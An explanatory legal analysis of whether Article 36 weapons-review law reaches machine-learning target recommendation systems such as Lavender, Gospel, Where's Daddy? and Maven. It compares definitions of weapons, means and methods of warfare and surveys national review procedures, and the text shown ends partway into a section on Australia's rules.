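# Can existing weapons review law evaluate machine-learning target recommendation systems?

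## What are target recommendation systems, and which law applies to them?

A target recommendation system is software that uses machine learning to propose people or objects as targets for a human to approve or reject. Armed forces use these systems to process more intelligence than human analysts could read in time. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, is relevant to them at two stages. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is legal before they field it, though lawyers disagree on how far that duty extends to software. Later, other rules of the same treaty determine whether each attack a commander orders is lawful.

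Four systems come up repeatedly in the public debate. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, relies largely on press reports to describe three that Israel used in its war with Hamas from 2023. Lavender cross-references data to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) does similar work for buildings, fortifications and other structures. Where's Daddy? tracks people the military has already picked out and alerts operators when they reach a given place, often their home. The fourth, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, merges intelligence feeds into one display where staff can pick targets, assign weapons to them and watch the result.

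Maven does more than the Israeli systems, and it is a target recommendation system in the strict sense only because it detects and proposes targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Maven's users increased from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

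All four are decision-support systems, an older and wider class of software that informs military decisions without carrying them out. Armed forces have used computers in this way for decades. As Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), traditional tools follow rules that programmers wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed is right whenever its formula and inputs are right. A machine-learning system extracts statistical patterns from large sets of data and applies them to new cases, often in a way that its users cannot retrace. If it infers from people's phone use whether they belong to an armed group, it will be wrong about some of them, however well its engineers do their work.

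### From data to strike

Targeting is a cycle of staff work that begins long before anyone fires. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses US, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and staff move back and forth between them.

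When a system looks for members of an armed group, intelligence staff first collect intercepted communications, phone locations, drone and satellite images, and biometric records. The software then scores people by how closely their data resemble data on people the military already suspects. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a person who becomes a potential target because data on his daily habits correlate with data on existing suspects. Somebody in the armed force has chosen a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on a list of potential targets.

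In Buchan's account of Lavender, analysts then examine whether the people on the list are lawful targets and send their recommendations to more senior intelligence officers, who make the final choice. Other staff then decide when, where and with what weapon to attack. Software now supports this work too. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, a Maven user can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and monitor its effects. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that in Iran the system also generated courses of action for the attacking units, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

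Once staff have a weapon in mind, they make a collateral damage estimate, a prediction of the harm that the strike will do to civilians near the target. Based on the estimate, they may look for a smaller bomb or a different hour, or cancel the strike. If the commander approves the strike, the force has to find the target again, since a man whom officers approved as a target last week may have moved. Where's Daddy? is used at this stage. The strike is followed by a damage assessment, which may inform the next round of targets.

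One target may therefore depend on several programs. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries chain together different algorithms, each with its own flaws, and that each builds on the output of others. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of Lavender and Where's Daddy? into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Roughly, the military must know what kind of person it may attack, whether a particular individual fits that description, and whether the person in its sights is that individual. It could attack a man it has misclassified, even if it has his correct address, or classify a man correctly but attack an address he has left.

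A 2019 American strike in Syria shows how hard it can be to locate the error in such a chain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe the software's role. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that the American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, named Barakat, lost an arm and told reporters that the three had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat.

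### Software that informs and weapons that execute

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI; some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant (a false positive) attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a recommendation system harms the civilian only if a human accepts the recommendation and acts on it.

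In practice, changing a setting may move the same equipment from one side of the line to the other. The US Patriot air defense system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages without the operator.

Connecting the software to weapons further shortens the path from recommendation to strike. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026 that elements of the software behind Maven allow a high degree of automation, in which the system connects sensor to weapon once a human approves the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link. That approval is the only human decision left in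 the arrangement, so human control over the strike depends on how well it is made.

Without any change to the equipment, a recommendation system can become what Blanchard and Bruun call a de facto autonomous weapon if operators approve whatever appears on the screen. Time pressure makes this more likely, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Blanchard and Bruun single out Gospel, which reportedly favors rapid cycles of recommendation, as a system that could become automated targeting in practice unless the military carefully controls who may authorize what.

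Official statements stress the human role. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, a US commander, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. The Israeli military has likewise said that it ensures meaningful human involvement before it attacks a target that an AI system has selected, according to an article in the periodical JUSTICE. These assurances establish that a human gives the order, but not how much examination comes first, and the time that operators spend on each recommendation is disputed. Staffing gives some reason for doubt. *Beyond Targeting* also reports that a US Army corps, using Maven, did with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Some of that reduction comes from faster data handling, but some may come from having fewer people in a position to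 notice that a target is wrong.

### What Article 36 requires

When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires the state to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit the use of the new item "in some or all circumstances". Lawand (2006) wrote the standard guidance, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes respect for the laws of war. Lawand interprets the article as aiming to prevent the use of weapons that would be unlawful in every circumstance and to restrict the use of those that would be unlawful in some. Over 170 states are parties to the Protocol. Israel and the United States are not, though both carry out weapons reviews.

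The four stages in the text cover a weapon's whole path into service. Study includes research that a state pays a company or university to do. Buchan argues that it also includes police surveillance software from the moment the state sees a military application for it. A review at this stage can be light, while development usually needs a more intensive one. Acquisition covers purchases. The buyer must reach its own conclusion and may not simply rely on the manufacturer's view of the law or on another state's approval. This matters when governments buy systems from software companies, which have an interest in making impressive claims about accuracy. Adoption means entry into service, when a shorter review may be enough if the earlier ones were sound. The ICRC recommends that states carry out the review as early as possible, and in any case before use.

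Reviewers begin with rules against particular weapons, such as the bans on poison and blinding lasers. None of the bans that Lawand lists concerns recommendation software, so a reviewer would move on to the general rules that apply to all weapons. Under these rules, the reviewer assesses the weapon's normal or expected use. A state need not foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

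A reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions on its use. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions for using it.

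### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction is the rule that a force may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Whether an attack complies depends partly on what the attacker knows. Buchan contrasts two soldiers who fire into dense woodland after hearing movement in the trees. One has no other information. The other is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports that the enemy is planning an attack from that wood. The first soldier's attack is probably indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, while the second's probably is not.

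The proportionality rule forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The law provides no formula for this comparison. A strike on a fighter at home, with family and neighbors around him, needs a larger military advantage to justify it than a strike on the same man alone on a road, so the rule is directly relevant to the use of Where's Daddy? to find people at home.

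Precautions in attack are the duties to do everything feasible to verify targets and to reduce civilian harm. They apply even when the expected harm is not excessive. For example, a commander who could spare civilians by waiting an hour, without losing any military advantage, should wait.

A target recommendation system is a source of information for all of these judgments. It can give a commander grounds to believe that someone is a combatant, much as the intelligence reports did for the soldier at the edge of the wood. The strength of those grounds depends on how often the system is right and on what else the commander knows.

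### Weapons law and targeting law

Weapons law requires a reviewer to decide whether armed forces can lawfully use a weapon in the conditions for which the state intends it, while targeting law requires a commander to decide whether a particular attack is lawful, given the target, the timing and the civilians nearby. Poison fails under weapons law because every use of it is unlawful. A precise missile passes, but a pilot who fires it at a crowded market breaks targeting law. The two bodies of law are easy to confuse because Article 51 of the Protocol covers both. It forbids weapons that armed forces cannot direct at a specific military objective, as well as attacks that they do not direct at one.

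The separation is incomplete, because reviewers must also consider some of the rules that govern a weapon's use. Lawand notes that commanders typically apply rules such as proportionality case by case in the field, but that reviewers must still consider them as far as a weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects allow. For example, a reviewer can foresee that a bomb with a very wide destructive radius will be hard to use lawfully against a target in a town, and can attach a condition that the military then writes into its rules of engagement. When commanders face situations that reviewers could not foresee, they can consult the legal advisers that Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to keep available.

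Machine-learning errors fit badly into this division of labor. The bomb's radius is roughly the same every time, so a reviewer who knows it knows something about each future strike. A reviewer of a recommendation system can use test results to estimate how often the software is wrong, but not to identify the people it will be wrong about. Buchan observes that when nobody can explain why a system distinguishes well in tests, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". The commander, by contrast, sees one name on a list and may not know how the system performed on thousands of others.

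Assaad and Dorsey (2025) conclude in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and that the greater challenge is how militaries use them, at a speed and volume that complicate compliance with the law. They add that use can move beyond what reviewers considered, as when operators began using Maven, originally a video analysis tool, for targeting. Unless a change is large enough to require a new review, the legal assessment of the tool ends before the first strike. Errors occur later, in entries for individual people or buildings, and the incorrect entries look like any others on the list.

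## Does a target recommender count as a weapon, means or method of warfare?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a review only for a weapon, means or method of warfare, and the Protocol does not define these terms. States and scholars have written their own definitions, and the same software can meet one but not another. If a target recommendation system is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, a state can deploy it without a weapons review, and lawyers may not consider it until a commander plans a strike.

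Several lawyers think that states must review such software, though they disagree about why. Buchan classifies Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? as means of warfare. In a 2020 article that Buchan discusses, Klonowska argues that decision-support systems at least amount to a method of warfare. Most of the narrower definitions of these terms come from governments, and some would exclude the software.

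### Weapons and weapon systems

The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offense or in defense. Lawyers therefore generally define a weapon as an instrument that can carry out attacks, meaning one that injures people or damages property in its normal or expected use. According to Buchan, some states also count operations that disable a computer network or delete data as attacks. For those states, code can be a weapon even if it causes no physical harm.

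A recommendation system is therefore not exempt merely because it is software. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, suggest that the criteria lawyers developed for cyber weapons can help determine which AI tools deserve scrutiny. But the comparison also shows why Lavender is hard to call a weapon. Malware that shuts down an air defense network does its damage by running, whereas Lavender produces a list of people, who come to no harm until somebody acts on it.

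Lavender might still be part of a weapon system, which many states review along with the weapon itself. Buchan reports that the Netherlands and Switzerland, in a 2017 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, counted a component as part of the system if it is an "integral element" of the weapon. In their example, a state that buys a targeting sensor and installs it as part of a missile system has to consider the sensor when it reviews the missile. Buchan extends the test to radars, sensors and software that are critical to enabling an attack.

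The software in Israel's Iron Dome air defense system is clearly an integral element of a weapon. It identifies an incoming rocket, predicts whether the rocket will hit a populated area, works out when an interception would be safe given the falling debris, decides to engage, and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan regards all of this as one weapon system because the chain from identification to engagement is continuous. People make several decisions between Lavender's list and a strike, so Lavender is not an integral element of the bomb.

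The answer could change if a military connected the software to its weapons. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programs that link decision-support software to real-time fire control, so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically for its user. If the software proposes a target and aims the gun at it, and the soldier only has to consent, a reviewer could reasonably treat the software as part of the weapon. The same software would not meet the test if it were used in an intelligence office to send names to analysts.

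The US Army adopted a stricter definition in 1979, according to *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute collection of nine states' definitions. The Army defined a weapon system as the weapon and the components it needs to operate, but included only components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property. A warhead has such an effect but a sensor does not, so on a literal reading even a missile's own sensor counted only because it was inside the missile. A target recommender's list of names also has no direct effect of this kind, so it would not have qualified.

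The Navy's definition, which Boulanin and Verbruggen also quote, did not require a direct effect, but it excluded launch platforms such as ships and aircraft. The Army has since replaced its 1979 regulation. Its *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) applies to weapons and weapon systems, and expressly includes any cyber capability that amounts to a cyber weapon. Under such a rule, a recommendation system needs a review only if it is a weapon or part of a weapon system.

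For this reason, the boundary of a weapon system matters much more in the United States than in the Netherlands or Switzerland. The two European states are parties to the Protocol, so if they decide that software is not part of a weapon system, they still have to consider whether it is a means or method of warfare. Buchan calls the boundary "rather academic" for states in that position. US policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. The US Department of Defense told SIPRI that its policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare. Its lawyers do advise on new methods where they think it appropriate, for example when someone proposes a new way of using a weapon they are already reviewing.

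### Means of warfare

Article 36 lists both "weapons" and "means", and the second word would add nothing if the two were synonyms. But lawyers once tended to treat them as synonyms, and some national rules still put them together. Belgium's military order, for instance, includes means of warfare in its definition of a weapon, which covers things designed to put people or equipment out of action. If the terms are synonyms, a recommendation system that is not a weapon cannot be a means either.

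Lawyers now usually distinguish means of warfare from weapons. Buchan adopts a definition from a 2003 article by Justin McClelland, in which means of warfare are items of equipment that are not weapons but "have a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that owns them. Germany's definition is similar but also includes defensive capability. Software that only picks out incoming drones for a base to shoot down would therefore fit Germany's definition better than McClelland's.

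Buchan concludes that the three Israeli systems meet McClelland's test because they help operators identify enemy fighters and structures. The fact that humans make the final decision does not change this conclusion. A skeptic could reply that the human decision makes the software's impact indirect, since a name on a list has no effect until an officer approves it.

The reply would succeed under the Army's 1979 definition, which required a direct effect on the person or property that the weapon hits. It is much weaker against McClelland's, which requires a direct impact on the capability of the attacking force. If software lets an intelligence unit produce a hundred potential targets a day instead of ten, the unit's force can attack more, even though an officer must still approve each strike. Buchan's conclusion therefore follows from McClelland's definition. How carefully the officer checks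 each name matters to the content of the review, but has little bearing on whether the state must conduct one.

### Methods of warfare

A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of drones. The Dutch and Swiss paper, which Buchan follows here, limits the term to "structural" uses and excludes tactics that soldiers choose on the battlefield. Germany's definition refers to a plan, concept or doctrine for how the military operates. The Dutch defense ministry likewise distinguishes long-term doctrine from a commander's decisions during an operation, and considers it impractical to formally review those decisions.

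The routine that an armed force builds around a computer program may well be a doctrine, even though the program itself is not. If a military regularly uses one program to list suspects and another to learn when they are at home, it has a settled way of choosing and attacking people, which would satisfy the German and Dutch descriptions of a method. According to Buchan's summary, Klonowska holds that decision-support systems may be means, but that what matters for Article 36 is that they at least amount to methods. This conclusion allows a reviewer to proceed without first settling whether software counts as equipment or how direct its impact must be.

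Calling the software a method also affects what a reviewer should examine. A review of Lavender as a means would naturally start with the program and its test results. A review of it as a method would also have to include the staff procedure, such as how many other sources an analyst consults before approving a name. Two armed forces could buy identical software and practice different methods if only one required independent evidence for each target.

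The ICRC also relies mainly on the category of methods. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* classed AI systems that states integrate into weapons as means of warfare, and those that influence how forces use weapons as methods. This definition of means is narrower than McClelland's, since it seems to exclude equipment that is separate from any weapon. Even so, the ICRC and Buchan agree that software like Lavender needs a review. The ICRC adds that reviewers must consider how people behave when they use these systems, including their automation bias.

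The submission is less definite about how far the legal duty extends. According to its annex, states "must" review a decision-support system that forms part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which a state expects to use a weapon system. For all other decision-support systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, states "should consider" a review, at a minimum as good practice. A target recommendation system probably belongs in the mandatory group, because choosing a target is a step in using a weapon. Lavender marks people as potential targets so that the military can attack them. A government would therefore have only a weak argument for avoiding the duty on the grounds that Lavender's list exists before anyone has selected a weapon and that some people on it may never be attacked.

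Blanchard and Bruun are more cautious than Buchan or the ICRC. They consider it clear that states must review autonomous weapons, but less clear how far this duty covers software that informs a human's legal judgment. They find it particularly uncertain whether the duty covers sub-components, such as critical pieces of software. In their view, states and experts had not yet addressed the question systematically as of June 2025.

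The national rules that Boulanin and Verbruggen collected give the same impression. Norway requires a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning, which seems to include most targeting software. New Zealand may review means and methods but acknowledges that it is hard to say which ones to include. The Netherlands has no strict definitions and reviews any instrument intended to cause harm or damage. A Dutch lawyer could argue either way about whether Lavender needs review, because its list harms nobody by itself but the military compiles it to attack people.

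### Four cases

The table below applies four tests to a missile's own sensor, a Lavender-type list of people, a terrain map, and a general language model inside a targeting platform. Some of the answers come from Buchan and the Dutch and Swiss governments. The rest follow from the wording of each test, and a government's lawyers might dispute several of them.

| Item | 1979 US Army definition | Integral element of a weapon | Means of warfare (McClelland) | Method of warfare |
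|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile's own sensor | Only as part of the missile itself | Yes | No need to decide, since it is part of a weapon | Not by itself |
| Lavender-type list of people | No | No, if people make decisions between the list and the strike | Yes | Yes, if its use is routine |
| Terrain map | No | Only if a weapon steers by it | No, if its purpose is navigation | Not by itself |
| Language model in a targeting platform | No | Only if the platform also controls the weapon | Yes, if it helps staff to choose targets | Yes, if staff routinely rely on it to choose targets |

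The missile's sensor is the easy case, since a reviewer would examine it under any of the tests, if only as part of the missile. It is also the best argument for reading Article 36 broadly. A sensor that has to tell a tank from a bus does much the same job as software that picks tanks out of drone footage for an analyst, and both will sometimes confuse the two. If Article 36 covered only the sensor, a state could avoid reviewing an image-recognition program by running it on a computer at headquarters instead of inside a missile. The program's location does matter, because an analyst at headquarters may have time to catch a mistake, but a reviewer would still need to find out whether analysts do catch them.

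The tests' results differ most for the Lavender-type list, which fails both tests for weapon systems but passes the tests for means and methods. A state that reviews only weapons and weapon systems could therefore approve the bomb, the aircraft's targeting sensor and the fuse without considering the software that recommended the target. A state that accepts McClelland's definition would also have to review that software.

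Depending on its use, the same terrain map could be outside Article 36 in one unit and relevant to a review in another. Buchan excludes AI systems that map the battlefield or help aircraft and ships to navigate. That is sensible for a map that a driver uses to find a bridge. But some cruise missiles steer by comparing the ground beneath them with a stored map, which makes the map as integral to the missile as any sensor. Staff may also use elevation data to work out whether a hill would shield a nearby village from a blast.

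The language model is harder still to classify, because its developer did not build it for war. Nobody would call it a means of warfare when a supply officer uses it to draft an email. But inside a targeting platform, the same model might rank potential targets, answer an analyst's questions about a suspect, or summarize intelligence reports. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a German rule that suits this case. Officials decide case by case whether to review a dual-use system, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, and may do so if its intended use clearly contributes to the conduct of warfare. That rule would cover a language model used to rank targets but not one used to draft emails.

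Summarizing is hard to classify because a model that summarizes can affect who is targeted without being asked to recommend anyone. If a file on a suspect contains forty reports, and the model's summary omits the one recording that he left the armed group last year, an analyst who reads only the summary may approve him as a target. A definition limited to software that proposes targets would not cover this error.

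It makes sense to treat the model as the Dutch and Swiss governments treat a missile's sensor. They expect reviewers of a missile to consider the sensor inside it, but do not require a separate review of every sensor on the market. Likewise, if the targeting platform is a means of warfare and its staff depend on the language model, the platform's reviewer should assess how well the model performs its tasks there. The state need not review the model as a separate product. None of the published definitions expressly requires this assessment, and Blanchard and Bruun find the law unclear on sub-components of this kind.

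### Would a broad reading cover every database?

The main practical objection to McClelland's definition is that it has no clear limit. Armed forces plan attacks with weather forecasts, population registers, phone directories and spreadsheets of fuel stocks, all of which improve their offensive capability to some degree. If they were all means of warfare, a small legal office would have to review much of the software the military owns. It would either delay ordinary purchases or approve them with little thought, and the systems that most needed attention would wait in the same queue.

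Defenders of the broad reading reply that it extends only to systems involved in targeting. Buchan takes this limit from a separate 2017 SIPRI report, under which a surveillance system needs a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". Article 36 would then cover Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? but not the fuel spreadsheet or the ship's navigation software.

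The reply works for those examples, but it excludes less than it appears to. Staff consult the weather forecast because cloud may block the laser that guides a bomb, and the population register to estimate how many civilians live near a target. Both contain information that the military uses in targeting. A lawyer who applied the SIPRI wording literally would again include many of the databases that worried the objector.

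A narrower limit would depend on what the state intends the software to produce. Software should count as a means of warfare if it is meant to produce assessments that bear on the lawfulness of a particular attack, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group or how many civilians a bomb would kill. A general weather service or population register would not count merely because someone consulted it. This limit is consistent with McClelland's requirement of a direct impact and the German emphasis on intended use, although neither source states it in these terms.

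Under this approach, reviewers would still give the databases some scrutiny as inputs to the software that relies on them. A reviewer of a program that predicts civilian deaths would want to know whether its population figures were collected before or after half the city fled, but would not need to conduct a separate legal review of the census. The ICRC similarly recommends that developers and users make sure the data behind these systems are reliable and representative of the place where the military will use the systems.

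Some borderline cases would remain, especially among general platforms to which a military keeps adding functions. Reviewing too many of these would probably do less harm than reviewing too few. A lawyer can establish in a short review that a mapping program has no role in choosing or assessing targets. But if a state wrongly classifies a target recommendation system as office software, it may begin striking people the system recommends as targets before any lawyer has seen the system's error rate.

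## Which states review new weapons, and do their reviews reach this software?

The usual estimate is that fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons, while Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties. The estimate comes from a 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths in *The Strategist*, an Australian commentary site, and Buchan still relied on it in 2026. Israel and the United States review new weapons but are not parties to the Protocol. If the estimate includes them, at most 17 parties, or about one in ten, are known to conduct the reviews that Article 36 requires of every party.

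The true number may be higher, because Article 36 does not require a standing committee. A government can set up a panel for a single purchase or give the job to one defense ministry official, and outsiders might never hear about it. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could carry out a review with a legal adviser's help, though perhaps not of a complex AI system, because the commander may be unable to reach the engineers who understand it. But informal reviews probably do not account for most of the gap. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, whom Buchan quotes, wrote in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure.

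The best-documented review procedures are those of the nine states that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed in 2017: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six countries in continental Europe. Australia also reviews weapons and has tried to develop common practice among states. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the second meeting on the subject that the Australian Defence Force convened, held in Sydney in April 2024 with experts from eight states. They discussed autonomous weapons, which states clearly have to review, rather than software that advises a human.

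### Does the duty bind states outside the treaty?

Israel and the United States operate the four best-known target recommendation systems, so it matters whether any law requires them to review new weapons. A treaty binds only its parties, while customary international law binds states more generally. But a customary rule exists only if states widely follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

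The case for a customary duty is based on the fact that over 170 states have joined the Protocol. International courts have sometimes treated very widespread participation in a treaty as evidence of a parallel customary rule, and Buchan notes that the evidence is stronger when successive treaties contain the same duty. The St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles, already contained a form of the review obligation.

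But a treaty with so many parties also makes custom hard to prove. When Norway reviews a missile, nobody can tell whether Norway believes that custom requires the review, because the Protocol requires it anyway. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, and it makes the behavior of the few states outside the treaty particularly important. Buchan reports that the United States carries out reviews as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews were the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but stopped short of accepting a duty to conduct them.

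The argument that customary law requires reviews is weak, because so few parties are known to comply and the United States openly denies the rule. The ICRC argues that Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, to which Israel and the United States do belong, also requires reviews of new weapons because it obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Buchan agrees, but considers this duty narrower than Article 36. Reviewers would have to consider only international humanitarian law, and the duty would apply only before a state fields a weapon, means or method, whereas Article 36 also covers study and development.

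Even this narrower duty would require a legal assessment of a system like Lavender before the first strike. A government could object that Article 1 sets a goal but no procedure, and that its lawyers ensure respect for the law by checking individual targets. The Israeli military says that it uses such systems only in the intelligence-gathering phase and that legal advisers review targets later. The objection has some force for a bomb whose behavior every adviser understands, but less for a machine-learning system, because an adviser cannot learn the system's error rate from one target's file.

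### How national reviews work

The table summarizes six of the procedures that Boulanin and Verbruggen described using governments' answers to a questionnaire. The information is from 2017, and some details may have changed since.

| State | Who reviews | When or how a review starts | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A commission of six permanent members, chaired by a legal adviser | The head of a weapons program notifies the defense ministry's legal department | Advisory, though the armed forces usually follow it |
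| Germany | A steering group under the ministry's legal directorate | At the earliest possible stage of a project | Binding unless overruled |
| Netherlands | A working group, then an advisory commission, then the minister | A service asks to buy or introduce a weapon or ammunition | Binding once the minister decides |
| New Zealand | The Director of Defence Legal Services | A new weapon system comes under consideration | Binding, with no appeal |
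| Norway | The Chief of Defence, with a committee for difficult cases | Usually at the concept or study phase | The committee's advice is not binding but carries significant weight |
| Sweden | An independent delegation that the government appoints | An agency reports a project to the delegation | Advisory, and the agency can appeal to the government |

Switzerland has required reviews before acquisition since 2007 and assigns them to the defense ministry's Law of Armed Conflict Section. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers at the defense ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre conduct the reviews.

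Outright rejection seems to be uncommon. The Dutch commission can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it, and by 2017 it had approved very few without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives that bind the armed forces. If rejection is likely, the reviewers tell the service early so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else. When a project does not meet legal requirements, the Swedish delegation encourages the agency to change the weapon's design or limit its use. German officials told SIPRI that a legal review alone determines the outcome in only a few cases, such as when a treaty bans the weapon absolutely.

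This approach could suit target recommendation systems. A reviewer who doubted such a system could require analysts to confirm each recommendation from an independent source, or limit the system to military vehicles and exclude people. Such a condition would bind every unit that used the software under the Dutch model, but would be advice in Belgium or Sweden.

### Getting the software in front of a reviewer

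Of the six procedures in the table, only Norway's expressly covers software of this kind, through its rule on systems that support operational planning. When Norwegian officials send an acquisition or development project to the ministry for approval, the file must also show that someone has made a legal assessment, unless the project obviously falls outside Article 36. A missing assessment would therefore be visible in the file.

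The other procedures depend more on someone recognizing that the software needs a review. In the Netherlands, a review begins when a service wants a new weapon or type of ammunition. A project officer buying a missile knows to request a review, but an intelligence unit that writes its own program for ranking suspects, or a headquarters that adds a targeting function to software it already licenses, may not think it is acquiring a weapon.

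Even if the unit notifies the lawyers, they may decide that the software does not need review. In Belgium, the head of the ministry's legal department passes a request to the review commission unless he or she concludes, after an in-depth examination, that the item is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. A list of names does not obviously fit Belgium's definition of a weapon, which also covers means of warfare, so this one official could end the process before the commission's technical and military members see the software.

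Calling the software's regular use a method of warfare would not guarantee a weapons review either. By 2017 the Dutch commission had reviewed only one method, and it expected such reviews to remain rare. The ministry usually examines long-term methods when it reviews military doctrine, with its legal directorate taking part. A Dutch unit's routine for using target recommendations could therefore receive legal advice without review by the weapons commission. That might be adequate if the people writing the doctrine also had the software's test results, but they could easily require analysts to verify each target without considering whether the analysts will have the time or evidence to do so.

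The procedures also differ in whether they would prompt a reviewer to check how often the software is wrong. Dutch reviewers do not usually consider a weapon's reliability, though they can if they receive relevant data. Boulanin and Verbruggen report the Dutch explanation that procurement staff already examine reliability closely, because the safety of personnel is paramount and budgets are limited. This division of labor is reasonable for a rifle that jams, since the person most at risk is probably the soldier holding it. But when a target recommendation system often mistakes civilians for fighters, its unreliability endangers the civilians and bears directly on distinction. Procurement staff might still judge the software good value despite these errors, because it never crashes and saves hundreds of hours of work.

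Germany's steering group, by contrast, must receive a technical description that includes the item's intended use, its actual effects, its reliability and any remaining risks. Under that requirement, lawyers reviewing Lavender would face the question of mistaken recommendations. The German rules set no limit on how often a system may be wrong, but they make it hard for a reviewer to approve the software without any information about its reliability.

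Reviewers must also be able to interpret that information. The Belgian commission's permanent members include a military doctor, and the Dutch commission includes the head of the military medical organization. Doctors can help assess what a bullet or a laser does to a human body, but they are less useful for deciding whether the results of a test on 500 people in one city apply to people in another. Buchan argues that reviewers need not be technical experts, but must have a "good grasp" of the technology and understand how engineers trained and tested a system. The Belgian and Dutch bodies can both call in outside experts, so a lack of permanent expertise need not prevent a good review, provided the lawyers recognize when they need a statistician.

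These bodies are also small. Sweden's delegation completed about two or three reviews a year when SIPRI surveyed it, and Norway's committee was required to meet only twice a year. That may be enough to review a new torpedo, but it leaves little time to review a general targeting platform with dozens of functions, each of which could fail in its own way.

Small states might try to save work by relying on a review by the country that developed the software. The Dutch commission never treats a private manufacturer's assurance of legality as sufficient, but it can give weight to another government's assessment if that government explains its reasoning or if past experience gives the commission reason to trust its reviews. New Zealand also takes other states' reviews into account. But a European government that bought an American targeting platform might find no weapons review to consult, because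 US policy does not require one for software outside a weapon system.

Norway's reviewers must also consider, as far as possible, the problems that arise when Norwegian forces operate alongside a state that has different legal obligations or interprets the same ones differently. For example, an ally's software might recommend a building as a target, and the coalition might assign the strike to a Norwegian aircraft. Norway may have reviewed the aircraft and the bomb without examining the software that recommended the target.

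### Australia's two sets of rules

Australia has much newer rules on military AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply to all AI for warfighting and supporting functions, including the most advanced general-purpose models. They bind the armed forces and two of the country's defense intelligence agencies. They adopt a definition of AI that expressly includes systems that produce recommendations, so they would clearly cover a target recommendation system.

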